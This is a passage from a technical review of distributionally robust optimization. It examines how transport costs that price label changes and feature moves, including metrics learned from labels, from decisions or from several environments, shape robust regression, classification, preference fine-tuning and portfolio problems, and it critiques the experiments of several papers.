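which is ordinary norm-regularized logistic regression. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* treats this as the natural choice for someone who is not interested in mislabelling. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* takes the opposite view, that ordinary regularization assumes exact labels and that this belief is untenable in most applications.

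The two losses differ by exactly m_i, because log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m. A flip therefore pays if m_i > λκ. Suppose λ equals ‖β‖_*. The ratio m_i/‖β‖_* is the distance d_i from the record to the decision boundary β·x = 0, measured in the ground metric and counted as negative for misclassified records. So flipping pays only for records that the model classifies correctly at a distance of more than κ from the boundary. The penalty is then

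$$\|\beta\|_*\Big(\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\;d_i-\kappa\}\Big).$$

With the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use, flips become worthwhile at a slightly shorter distance, between κ/2 and κ.

Suppose the coefficients are 2 and 1 and distance is Euclidean, so that ‖β‖_* = √5 ≈ 2.24. Of ten correctly classified records, one is at a distance of 3 from the boundary and nine are at 0.5. With κ = 1 and a budget of 0.1, the adversary can flip one label. Flipping the distant record's label raises its loss by 6.71 and the average loss by 0.67. Using the same budget to move features would raise the average by at most 0.22, the penalty in ordinary regularized regression. The other nine records are not worth flipping, since each flip would raise the total loss by only 1.12, while feature moves with the same transport cost could raise it by up to 2.24.

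If more than a share δ/κ of the records lie beyond κ, the budget cannot cover every worthwhile flip. The best λ then rises above ‖β‖_*, and the adversary flips only the records with the largest margins. If budget is left over after the flips, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* shows that the adversary should use it to move an ever smaller fraction of a single record ever farther away. A finite κ therefore penalizes confidence as well as large coefficients, mostly through the records with the largest margins.

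### A lower limit for the label price

If the label price κ is at most twice the budget, robust training can do no better than ignore the features. With a budget of 0.1, this happens at any label price of 0.2 or less. The adversary can then flip the labels of a random half of the data, so each record's margin is m or −m with equal probability. Since the logistic loss is convex, the average of its values at m and −m is at least its value at 0, which is log 2. No model can therefore guarantee a worst-case loss below log 2, and a model with all coefficients at zero achieves it by giving every record a probability of 50%. The same argument works for the hinge loss.

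If the boundary has records on both sides, no record is farther from it than the diameter of the data, which is the largest distance between two records. With the logistic loss, a label price κ above the diameter therefore has the same effect as an infinite one. The useful values of κ lie between twice the budget and the diameter.

### Label noise, label shift and changed outcomes

A finite label price lets the adversary flip labels while the features stay fixed, as label noise does. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, the correctly labelled data lie within a transport cost of 0.05κ, so a budget of that size covers them. But the adversary flips labels that the model predicts well rather than repairing wrong ones, because a repair usually lowers the loss. In the example with ten records, flipping a random 10% of the labels would raise the average loss by 0.17 in expectation, a quarter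 of the worst-case rise. Human annotators probably err most on ambiguous records near the boundary, where flips raise the loss even less.

The loss function can also protect against noisy training labels, in place of the transport cost. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) reports that the solutions of its robust problems were remarkably resilient when some labels were flipped. Its analysis counts only records with margins between 0 and 1, so a mislabelled record far on the wrong side of the boundary does not affect the fit.

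Changed outcomes are a better match. Suppose the largest employer in a town closes, and borrowers with excellent files start to default. Their features are the same as before, their labels differ, and the model was confident about them. If they make up 4% of borrowers, the shift costs 0.04κ. Under a feature-only cost, the adversary could imitate it only by exchanging features between good and bad borrowers, as with the blood marker. (How often outcomes change in this way in real data is a question for the evidence on recorded shifts.)

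Label shift is now possible too, but its transport cost is higher than that of the label flips alone. In the clinic example, 10% of visitors have flu, and 90% of people with flu and 10% of the others have a fever. A change in fever status is a move of length 1. If the share with flu rises to 15%, the labels of 5% of visitors must change. The share with a fever also rises, from 18% to 22%, so the fever status of 4% must change, and the total cost is 0.05κ + 0.04. In the January epidemic, where the share with flu rises to 50%, the total is 0.4κ + 0.32, which is 0.72 at κ = 1. This is more than κ/2, so a model that is robust to the epidemic ignores fever. The same holds for any label price κ up to 3.2.

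The transport cost of the hospital's shift towards older patients also becomes finite. It equals the average change in age and the other features, plus κ times any rise in the share of heart attacks. The feature changes probably account for most of this cost, and a finite κ does not reduce their contribution. Increasing the share of a distant group has the same transport cost as before.

### What experiments found about κ

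*Regularization via Mass Transportation* tested label prices of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and infinity by training a linear support vector machine on 500 images to tell apart similar handwritten digits (1 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9). Results were averaged over 100 random draws, with 12,000 test images. A price of 0.25 gave the best accuracy at every budget, and accuracy fell markedly at lower and higher prices. The length of a move was the largest change in any pixel, so with pixel values between 0 and 1, flipping a label at this price costs as much as making every pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the full range. The best accuracy was only slightly above that of ordinary regularization, but it held over a much wider range of budgets, which should make the budget easier to choose.

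In the experiment with nonlinear boundaries and every setting chosen by cross-validation, the gain from allowing labels to change at a finite transport cost depended on the kernel. For classifying 3 against 8, it raised accuracy over ordinary regularization from 95.2% to 97.0% with a polynomial kernel, but only from 97.0% to 97.2% with a Gaussian kernel. Switching from the polynomial to the Gaussian kernel under ordinary regularization therefore improved accuracy as much as allowing label changes with the polynomial kernel.

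Choosing the label price by cross-validation gave small gains over ordinary regularization on ten standard datasets of up to 1,000 records. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability (in percent) that the model ranks a random positive record above a random negative one. Across three distances and ten datasets, the cross-validated price did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, tied in one and lost in five. The median gain was half a point, while scores typically varied by several points between random splits. In a further test on 9,963 photographs labeled with 20 kinds of object, mean average precision rose from 69.92 to 70.69. Four kinds accounted for nearly all of that gain, and for most of the others the two methods were within a few hundredths of a point of each other.

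Like the square-root Lasso experiments, these tests involved no shift. The success of κ = 0.25 is evidence that it limits overfitting, perhaps by penalizing overconfidence, but is little evidence of robustness to label noise or changed outcomes.

Recent work has tested the label price on data with flipped labels. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, train fault detectors for industrial machines at several sites that do not share their records. One version adds random noise to what each site sends, to protect individual records. The main data are 1,600 simulated pump records in four classes, with 15% of the training labels flipped and a constant offset on five test features. They also use five small public datasets with 10% of the training labels flipped, and choose κ and the budget by cross-validation. Dividing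 the budget by the label price shows how many flips each setting could cover:

| Setting | κ | Budget | Share of labels the budget can flip | Share actually flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps, with privacy noise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% | 15% |
| Pumps, without privacy noise | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 15% |
| Public data, with privacy noise (largest share on the grid) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 12% | 10% |
| Public data, without privacy noise (largest share on the grid) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 4% | 10% |

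The noise rate clearly did not determine these values, since the same pumps with the same flipped labels got a price four times as high in one version as in the other. After the features are rescaled, no two training records are more than 1 apart, so at κ = 2 flipping a label costs at least twice as much as moving any record to another. The private robust method was the most accurate of the private methods on the pumps wherever the privacy noise left a usable signal, and it came first on three of the five public datasets. On Seeds, the clearest case among those with complete scores, its average score across classes was 0.733, against 0.690 and 0.620 for the two private alternatives, with standard deviations above 0.1. The grids contain no infinite price, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of κ from that of the rest of the method.

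### Continuous outcomes

For regression, the outcome can move by any amount, and the natural cost with squared error is

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x'-x\|^2+\kappa^2\,(y'-y)^2 .$$

Suppose the adversary moves the features by a and the outcome by b. The prediction error grows by at most ‖β‖_* a + b, and a move of length one satisfies a² + κ²b² = 1. The largest possible growth is the square root of ‖β‖_*² + 1/κ². This number takes the place of the dual norm in the exact formula for linear regression:

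$$\text{worst-case RMSE}=\mathrm{RMSE}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\|\beta\|_*^2+1/\kappa^2}.$$

In the two-feature example with Euclidean distance, the penalty is √6 ≈ 2.45 at κ = 1 and √9 = 3 at κ = 0.5. At κ = 0.5, the worst move of length one shifts the features by 0.75 and the outcome by 1.33, and the outcome shift accounts for 44% of the transport cost.

One might expect the higher penalty to shrink the coefficients more. It shrinks them less, because a model with no coefficients at all still pays 1/κ:

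| κ | Penalty with coefficients 2 and 1 | Penalty with both at zero | Saving from dropping the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If apartment prices rise for reasons unrelated to the features, the rise affects every linear model equally, and shrinking the coefficients does not help. An adversary who uses part of the budget on such label changes has less left for shifts that the choice of model can guard against. With unsquared distances and a loss of slope 1, such as absolute error, the formula in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* gives a penalty of δ times the larger of ‖β‖_* and 1/κ, where κ is the price of label changes. At κ = 0.25, the penalty is constant when the dual norm of the coefficients is below 4, so it does not shrink them. The paper describes finite prices as more intuitively appealing than infinite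 ones, which is true of them as descriptions of uncertainty. But lowering κ in a regression for extra robustness gives a model closer to ordinary least squares at the same budget.

The label price has a clear meaning when the quantity of interest is the average outcome. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Kimura and Tamano, 2026) studies clinical trials that add patients from an earlier trial to their own control group. Its cost is the distance between the patients' characteristics plus |y − y'|, which fixes the price at 1. Moving characteristics doesn't change the average outcome, so the adversary uses the whole budget on outcomes and can shift the average by at most δ. (For a yes-or-no outcome, the average must also stay between 0 and 1.) A price of κ would change this bound to δ/κ, so setting the price to 1 just expresses the budget in units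 of the outcome. A doctor can then discuss whether response rates in two trials might differ by 5 points, which is much easier than deciding how many units of feature distance a response is worth.

The method subtracts the worst-case bias from the estimated effect and chooses the weight on the old data that maximizes statistical power. In simulations with continuous outcomes and a budget of 1.5 times the estimated distance between the trials, the false positive rate stayed below 3%, against a target of 2.5%. Simply pooling the data gave a false positive rate of 100% in one scenario.

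In an example with real colorectal cancer data, 12.8% of current control patients responded to treatment, compared with 36.7% of 610 earlier ones. With a budget of zero, the method borrowed the equivalent of 294 earlier patients, and the estimated effect of the new drug fell from 15.6 points to 6.5. With a budget of 0.05 it borrowed 12, and at 0.10 and above it borrowed none. Kimura and Tamano describe the result at zero as an optimal balance between efficiency and validity. That description seems hard to defend, because the gap in response rates alone puts the two samples at least 0.239 apart under the paper's own transport cost.

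### One price for every change

The simplest cost of all charges 1 for any change, however small or large. The cheapest plan then leaves in place all the probability that the two distributions share and moves the rest, so the discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{OT}_c(P,Q)=1-\sum_z\min\{P(z),Q(z)\}=\frac12\sum_z|P(z)-Q(z)| ,$$

the *total variation distance*. It ignores geometry. On the hospital ward, turning a 1-day stay into a 3-day stay now costs the same as turning a 2-day stay into one. Doubling the distant group of patients from 10% to 20% costs 0.1, however far away the group lies. On the other hand, a scale that reads a hundredth of a unit too high changes every record and costs 1, the highest value possible. And since distance is free, the adversary sends every record it moves to the point with the highest loss. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite at any positive budget.

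Total variation is therefore mostly useful where there are few possible destinations and no sensible distance between them. Labels are such a case. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use it to fine-tune language models on human preferences. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, of which people preferred one. The margin m measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred response than a reference model does, and the loss is again logistic. A reversed preference costs 1, and each example has its own budget ρ for reversals, which is then simply the probability that the preference is wrong. The worst-case loss has the closed form

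$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\,\max\{m,0\}.$$

The robust loss is lowest at a margin of m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.94 for ρ = 0.05. At that margin the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 95%, so training no longer pushes the model towards certainty. When ρ is at least ½, the best margin is zero, for the same reason that a label price of twice the budget makes a classifier useless. Each example has its own budget, so the adversary cannot concentrate it on the most confident examples as it does in robust logistic regression. Prompts and groups of users also have separate budgets, so nobody has to decide how far a prompt must move to count as much as one reversed preference.

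Jian and Yang tested this by reversing some of the training preferences. When the reversals were random, a competing method designed for random errors did best, and their method generally beat standard training. When an attacker reversed the preferences with the largest margins, their method did best at high reversal rates, as one would expect from a penalty on large margins. The best ρ varied by task and model. On an instruction-following test, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.5 with standard training, 63.6 with ρ = 0.01 and 65.6 with ρ = 0.05. An 8-billion-parameter model did better with ρ = 0.005 (79.6) than with ρ = 0.01 (77.5).

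Another experiment changed the preferences themselves between training and test by blending two scoring rules. For the smallest model, robustness to reversed preferences alone, the component designed for this shift, raised average accuracy from 82.9% to 83.3%, while robustness to moved prompts alone raised it to 85.0%. A transport cost that seems to describe a shift is therefore not necessarily the best protection against it.

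### Evidence for a label price

A label price is an exchange rate between label changes and feature movement, and it can be set from one estimate of each. Suppose experts relabel a sample and find 5% of the labels wrong, and repeated measurements suggest that features drift by 0.2 standard deviations on average. A budget of 0.2 then covers the drift, and a price of 0.2/0.05 = 4 makes the same budget exactly cover the label errors. The uncertainty set contains either change at full size, and mixtures such as half of each, but not both at full size. Doubling the budget covers both at once, but it also allows 10% of the labels to be wrong. Another option is to give labels and features separate budgets, as Jian and Yang do. This seems better whenever the two kinds of change have unrelated causes, because it needs no exchange rate.

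SkWDRO's *Recipe for a good ground-cost for Wasserstein-DRO*, the guide to a software library for robust training, suggests trying several values of κ, and most users will probably do so. Its formula multiplies the feature distance by 1/(1 + κ) and the label distance by κ/(1 + κ). Raising κ from 1 to 10 therefore increases the transport cost of changing labels and also divides the cost of moving features by 5.5. A comparison at a fixed budget mixes the two effects, so the budget needs retuning for every κ.

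Cross-validation picks the price for changing a label that predicts best on held-out records. Those records come from the same source as the training data, so if 10% of the training labels are wrong, about 10% of the held-out labels are wrong too, and correct predictions on those records count as errors. A small set of carefully checked labels would give a better measure of label noise, and records from a later period would give a better measure of how outcomes have changed.

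## Metrics learned from labels and from the decision at hand

The transport cost of changing a label is a single number, so a user can try several values. With 30 features, though, a matrix with one weight for each feature and one for each pair has 465 different entries, too many to choose by trial and error. Researchers therefore compute the matrix from the training data, using either the labels or the decision the user has to make.

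### A matrix of prices

A *Mahalanobis cost* weights squared distance by a matrix Λ. With changes of the label excluded as before, it is

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}(x'-x)^\top\Lambda\,(x'-x) & \text{if } y'=y,\\ \infty & \text{if } y'\neq y.\end{cases}$$

If Λ is diagonal, Λ_jj is the transport cost of moving feature j by one unit. Nonzero off-diagonal entries make the cost of moving two features together lower or higher than the sum of the costs of moving each separately.

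The exact formula for linear regression holds for any norm, so all that remains is the dual norm, the largest rise β·u over moves u with uᵀΛu ≤ 1. Let Λ^½ be the matrix whose square is Λ, and write v = Λ^½u. The condition now limits the Euclidean length of v to 1, and the rise becomes (Λ^(−½)β)·v. It is largest when v points along Λ^(−½)β, and its value there is the length of that vector:

$$\|\beta\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{\beta^\top\Lambda^{-1}\beta}\;=\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\beta_j^2/\Lambda_{jj}}\quad\text{if }\Lambda\text{ is diagonal.}$$

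The worst-case RMSE is then RMSE + √δ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}. The penalty uses the inverse of Λ because a given transport budget moves the data farthest in the directions where Λ puts the least weight on movement. Coefficients along those directions are therefore penalized most.

For the coefficients 2 and 1, let Λ = diag(1, 1/4), so that moving x₂ costs a quarter as much as moving x₁. The penalty is √(4/1 + 1/(1/4)) = √8 ≈ 2.83, compared with 2.24 under Euclidean distance. The most harmful move of length one, measured in each metric, changes from (0.89, 0.45) to (0.71, 1.41), and x₂'s share of the rise in the prediction grows from a fifth to half.

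A diagonal Λ does nothing that a change of units could not do. Halving the unit of x₁ is the same as using diag(4, 1), which is 4 times diag(1, 1/4) and so has the same relative prices. Off-diagonal entries add something new. Take the two thermometers in one room, and let Λ⁻¹ have ones on the diagonal and a number ρ in the other two places:

| Model | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | 3 | 3 |
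| 2x₁ + x₂ | 2.93 | 1.18 |
| 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 2.92 | 0.67 |

With ρ = 0.9, the transport cost of moving both readings in the same direction is low, and splitting the weight between the thermometers hardly helps. With ρ = −0.9, the low-cost shifts move the readings in opposite directions, and the errors cancel in a model that weights both equally.

The table also suggests reading Λ⁻¹ as the covariance matrix of feature drift. If the features drift at random with covariance matrix S, the prediction changes by a random amount with standard deviation √(βᵀSβ), which is the penalty with S in place of Λ⁻¹. So someone who knows how the features tend to drift, and which of them drift together, could use S⁻¹ as Λ. But a single training set contains no drift, so S can't be estimated from it.

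### Prices from the spread of the data

The obvious substitute is Λ = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. The penalty is then √(βᵀΣβ), the standard deviation of the model's predictions. Changing the features' units, or recoding them linearly in any other way, no longer affects the penalty.

With this choice, robust training of a linear regression multiplies every least-squares coefficient by the same number. This is because the mean squared error of a model with a free intercept equals that of least squares plus the variance of the difference between the two models' predictions. Among all models whose predictions have a given spread, the one closest to least squares is a scaled-down copy of it. If least squares explains half of the variance of the outcome and the budget is 0.1, the multiplier is 2/3. The robust model therefore ranks apartments by price in the same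 order as least squares, and the features keep their relative weights.

The choice of cost also matters in principal component analysis, which summarizes many features by the few directions along which the data vary most. *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) finds that under a Euclidean cost, the robust version ranks candidate sets of directions in the same order as ordinary PCA. Robustness changes the answer only if the cost treats directions unequally, so the paper concludes that choosing the cost is a separate modelling problem.

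### Prices from the labels

*Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2017) uses the labels to decide which directions should have a high transport cost. It borrows a method from *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information* (Xing, Jordan and colleagues, 2002), which lets users show a clustering algorithm which examples they consider similar. The 2017 paper replaces the user's judgments with labels. Two records count as similar if they are near neighbours with the same label, and as dissimilar if their labels differ. The method then finds the Λ that minimizes the total squared distance between similar pairs while keeping the total distance between dissimilar pairs at 1 or more.

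Suppose there are two features, and the squared differences between similar records sum to 1 in each. There are two dissimilar pairs, one differing by 2 in x₁ only and the other by 1 in x₂ only. For a diagonal Λ, the task is to minimize Λ₁₁ + Λ₂₂ subject to 2√Λ₁₁ + √Λ₂₂ ≥ 1. The solution is Λ₁₁ = 0.16 and Λ₂₂ = 0.04. Because records with different labels lie farther apart in x₁, the transport cost weights squared movement in x₁ four times as heavily as in x₂. Up to a constant factor, this is the matrix diag(1, 1/4) again.

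As printed, the method in the 2017 paper also squares the distances between dissimilar pairs, which changes the result. The condition in the example becomes 4Λ₁₁ + Λ₂₂ ≥ 1, and the best solution is Λ₁₁ = 1/4 and Λ₂₂ = 0. Moving x₂ then has zero transport cost, so robust training has to drop x₂. *Distance Metric Learning vs Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2008) points out that the squared condition always produces a matrix of rank one, so that only one direction has a nonzero transport cost. A linear model that has to withstand every zero-cost move can use only that direction, so only its scale and intercept would be left to train. The experiments probably used the unsquared condition, since a follow-up by the same group takes its update step from Xing and colleagues.

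The penalty formulas in the paper also contain two slips. The formula for linear regression raises the residuals to the power 1/2 instead of 2. The theorem for logistic regression gives the penalty δ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} under the squared cost, but the proof uses the unsquared distance, and the result holds only for the unsquared distance. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states the result with the unsquared distance for both the logistic and hinge losses, but it penalizes the distance of β from coefficients known in advance instead of from zero.

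Whether the transport cost is squared matters when coding the formula. With the squared cost and a small budget, the general approximation gives a logistic penalty of about √δ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} times the root mean square of the probabilities that the model assigns to the wrong labels. If each wrong label gets a probability of 0.1, the penalty is a tenth of √δ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}, and it shrinks further as the model becomes more confident. With the unsquared cost, the penalty does not depend on the model's confidence.

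The learned metric makes sense as a regularizer. Features that separate the labels get a high transport cost and a light penalty, while features that hardly separate them get a low transport cost and a heavy penalty. Statisticians had long used such adaptive penalties, and Blanchet and colleagues present their method as a way to set their weights.

A metric learned from labels is much harder to defend as a description of shifts, because using it amounts to assuming that the features that best predict the outcome will drift least. Suppose a hospital buys new blood pressure cuffs that read 10 units too high. Blood pressure separates patients who have heart attacks from those who don't, so the learned metric gives this shift a high transport cost. The model therefore keeps a large coefficient on blood pressure, and the new cuffs distort every prediction. Meanwhile the model is well protected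 against changes in features it barely uses. Labels from one training set can help identify which features matter there, but not which will drift. The metric also gives a high transport cost to changes in a feature that predicts the label only by an accident of how the data were collected. A method needs records from several environments to recognize such a feature.

### Distances in a transformed feature space

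Sometimes no matrix describes which records are alike. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate this with data that lie along a winding curve in the plane, where a positive record can be close to a negative one in a straight line but far from it along the curve. For such cases they first apply a transformation Φ and measure the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x'), again weighted by a learned Λ. The transformation must be continuous and must map different records to different points. The transformation x², for instance, maps 3 and −3 to the same point, so the adversary could turn one into the other at zero transport cost.

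Take one feature, Φ(x) = (x, x²) and equal weights. Moving a record from 0 to 1 costs 1² + 1² = 2. Moving it from 10 to 11 costs 1² + 21² = 442. Near a point x, a small step of size h costs about (1 + 4x²)h², so the price of a step depends on where the record lies. There is no longer a single dual norm for the whole dataset. For small budgets, the penalty becomes

$$\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{g_i^2}{1+4x_i^2}},$$

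where g_i is the slope of the loss at record i. Records far from zero contribute little unless the loss is very steep there. This suits a quantity that is unlikely to change much at the extremes, and it is wrong for a sensor whose errors grow with the reading. Without a general penalty to minimize, Blanchet and colleagues solve the dual problem numerically, with a smooth approximation to the adversary's best move.

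### Results on small datasets

The experiments use six public datasets from the UCI repository (the paper's text mentions five, but its table has six). The training sets are very small, and each figure is an average over 200 random splits. The baseline is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Log loss is the average logistic loss on the test records, so lower is better.

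| Dataset | Features | Training records | Accuracy, L1 | Accuracy, learned metric | Log loss, L1 | Log loss, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 30 | 40 | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.428 | 0.126 |
| BN | 4 | 20 | 0.930 | 0.919 | 0.340 | 0.275 |
| QSAR | 30 | 80 | 0.646 | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.557 |
| Magic | 10 | 30 | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.610 | 0.571 |
| MB | 20 | 30 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.910 | 0.613 |
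| SB | 56 | 150 | 0.811 | 0.887 | 0.588 | 0.333 |

Accuracy rose clearly on QSAR, SB and Magic and a little on BC, but not on BN or MB. Log loss fell on all six datasets. The version with transformed features, which used linear and quadratic terms, was within 0.003 of the plain version's accuracy on every dataset except BN, where its accuracy was 0.931.

Part of these gains seems to come from a weak baseline. A strong enough L1 penalty sets all coefficients to zero, which gives a log loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. But the L1-penalized model did worse than that on QSAR and MB. On QSAR it was also less accurate than unpenalized logistic regression, which reached 0.701. Cross-validation on such small samples evidently chose poor penalties for it.

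The experiments also lack a more basic comparison, a run with an unweighted Euclidean cost. An L1 penalty corresponds to measuring distance by the largest change in any feature, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from learning Λ and how much from replacing the L1 penalty with a Euclidean one. Like the earlier experiments, these draw training and test records from the same source, so they don't show any protection against a shift.

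Learning a matrix from 20 or 30 records also adds noise. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, acknowledge that the learned metric can make the test error highly variable, and they add a second adversary to the metric learning. They assume that only a share α of the pairs is correctly classified as similar or dissimilar, and choose Λ for the least favourable selection of pairs, which consists of the similar pairs farthest apart and the dissimilar pairs closest together. With α at 90%, accuracy stayed within a point of the original method on all six datasets, and its standard deviation across splits fell on all six, for example from 0.032 to 0.025 on MB. With α at 50%, the log loss was slightly higher than the original's on every dataset. Even with this change, the metric is learned from the labels of a single dataset.

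### Prices tuned to the decision

Another approach starts from the decision. A Euclidean ambiguity set allows moves in every direction, including those that hurt the decision most. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, look for a set that leaves out as many harmful distributions as possible but still contains the distribution P\* that generated the data. The worst-case loss is then still an upper bound on the loss under P\*, and a lower bound is more useful. With w for the decision and a required probability of 90%, the problem is

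$$\min_{\Lambda}\;\Big\{\min_{w}\;\max_{Q:\;\mathrm{OT}_\Lambda(\hat P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell_w(z)\Big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big\{\mathrm{OT}_\Lambda(\hat P,P^*)\le\delta\big\}\ge 0.9 .$$

The inner level of the problem is ordinary robust training for a given Λ, and the outer level changes Λ to lower the resulting worst-case loss. Without the condition on the right, the best Λ would make the transport cost of every move extremely high, which would shrink the set to the training data alone.

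Because P\* is unknown, Ohnemus and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate the probability in the condition. The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the true distribution. It draws new datasets of the same size from the records, with replacement, and measures how far each lies from the original. The estimate is the share that lies within the budget. On the ward with stays of 1, 2 and 6 days, there are 27 equally likely resamples. Under squared distance, 25 of them lie within 17/3 ≈ 5.67 of the records. The other two contain only 1-day stays or only 6-day stays. A budget of 17/3 has an estimated coverage of 93%, while any smaller budget covers at most 18 resamples, or 67%.

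The algorithm draws the resamples once, at the start. It then fixes the budget at the smallest value that reaches the required coverage under Euclidean distance. From there it changes Λ in small steps that lower the worst-case loss, adding a large penalty whenever too many resamples fall outside the set.

For a portfolio, the data are the returns of several assets, the decision w is how to divide the money among them, and the risk measure is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. If returns follow a normal distribution, the uncertainty adds a constant times √δ‖w‖_{Λ⁻¹} to the risk, so tuning Λ means searching for a matrix that makes this norm small for a good portfolio. Ohnemus and colleagues simulated 50 markets with three assets each and drew ten datasets from each. On average, tuning lowered both the worst-case risk and the actual risk on the true distribution, with larger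 gains for smaller datasets. Simulations with ten assets, discrete distributions and mixtures of normal distributions also showed average gains.

In the regression experiments, the outcome can move as well as the feature, so Λ sets the transport cost of moving the two jointly. With absolute error and the unsquared distance, the penalty is δ times the Λ⁻¹-weighted length of the vector (−w, 1), which points in the direction that changes the residual fastest. The penalty is small only if the transport cost is high for moves away from the fitted line, though it can be low for moves along the line. The experiments used ten simulated linear relations, and in four of them noise accounted for more than half of the outcome's variance. On average, both the worst-case error and the error on the true distribution fell.

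All these results compare the tuned cost with its starting point, the Euclidean set with the bootstrapped budget. If that set was too large, a smaller budget would also have lowered the risk, without changing the set's shape. A Euclidean set with a cross-validated budget would have been a harder test.

The coverage estimate is also rough. The two-asset illustration and the single-line regression used 20 resamples or fewer, and with 20, a coverage of 90% means that 18 lie inside the set. If the set contained only 75% of all possible resamples, a random 20 would still include 18 or more from inside it about 9% of the time. Tuning Λ against the same 20 resamples throughout also biases the estimate upward. In the portfolio simulations, the tuned sets contained the true distribution with high probability, while sets tuned without the coverage condition could shrink until they excluded it. Ohnemus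 and colleagues name the lack of a theoretical guarantee as a key limitation.

Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, offer such a guarantee for controllers of systems with random disturbances, such as a warehouse's stock. They tune Λ to lower the operating cost in simulated runs from many starting states. They then multiply the budget, measured in squared distance, by the largest weight in Λ. The transport cost of any move is at most that weight times the move's squared Euclidean length, so the new set contains every distribution in the original Euclidean set. It therefore contains the true distribution with at least the same probability.

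However, a set that contains the Euclidean set cannot have a lower worst case. For Λ = diag(1, 1/4), the largest entry is 1, the budget stays the same, and the two-feature penalty rises from 2.24 to 2.83. Wu and colleagues report better performance than conventional robust control on a numerical example and an inventory problem, and they describe the learned sets as less conservative. At an equal starting budget, the learned sets cannot be less conservative in worst-case cost, so the gains must come from extra protection in well-chosen directions or from a smaller budget.

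### Sampling error and later shifts

The condition in the two-level problem concerns P\*, the distribution behind the training data. The bootstrap measures sampling error, which is how much one sample from P\* differs from another. If last year's records contain no market crash, resampling them cannot produce one.

For the portfolio, we can calculate how much protection against later shifts the tuning gives up. If all returns change by the same vector u, the average transport cost is uᵀΛu. The largest loss such a shift can cause within the budget is therefore √δ‖w‖_{Λ⁻¹}, which equals the penalty for the average loss. For a given portfolio and budget, lowering the penalty reduces the largest loss from a uniform shift that the set covers by the same amount.

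Suppose a portfolio holds two assets in equal parts. With returns in percentage points and a budget of 200, the Euclidean set covers a fall of 10 points in both assets, because 10² + 10² = 200, and the penalty is 10. If resampling moves the returns equally in all directions, the coverage condition roughly fixes the sum of two weights, one on moving the assets together and one on moving them apart. Both start at 1. Tuning can raise the first to 1.9 and lower the second to 0.1, which reduces the penalty to 7.3 and hardly changes the estimated coverage. But the set now covers a joint fall of only 7.3 points. It also now covers one asset rising by 32 points while the other falls by 32, which does not affect this portfolio.

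The two-asset illustration of Ohnemus and colleagues follows the same pattern. Tuning raises the transport cost of moving probability towards the region where both assets do badly, so distributions with much probability there drop out of the set. A crash shifts probability towards that region. In the regression experiments, tuning raises the transport cost of moves away from the fitted line, so the tuned set loses protection against changes in the outcome given the features.

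The objection therefore holds only against using the method for a purpose not claimed for it. Someone worried only about a small sample needs no more protection in harmful directions than sampling error requires. The simulations test this case, since they draw the test data from the same distribution as the training data. But someone worried about next year's market should not use a set tuned this way, because the tuning removes the distributions that do the most harm, whether or not they are likely to occur.

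Two newer methods keep the transport cost fixed and jointly learn the centre and radius of the ambiguity set. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a learned forecast distribution as the centre and applies the method to portfolios. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also studies how stable the learned set is. Moving the centre seems the better response to a predictable shift, such as a seasonal pattern, because the radius then only has to cover the forecast error.

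When one cannot forecast the shift, the coverage condition in the two-level problem needs different evidence. For example, an investor with returns for twenty past years could require the set around each year's returns to contain the next year's returns in 90% of cases. Tuning would still raise the transport cost of harmful directions, but only as far as the recorded year-to-year changes allow. If both assets had often fallen together from one year to the next, the transport cost of moving them together could not rise to 1.9.

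## Feature weights learned from several environments

Data from several environments contain drift that a single training set lacks. If two hospitals use different scanners, comparing their records can show which measurements depend on the scanner. *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses such comparisons to set a separate transport cost for each feature. The method, Stable Adversarial Learning, is meant to keep the adversary from perturbing the signals a model can rely on, which is easy to do if every feature has the same transport cost.

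### What equal prices do to a reliable feature

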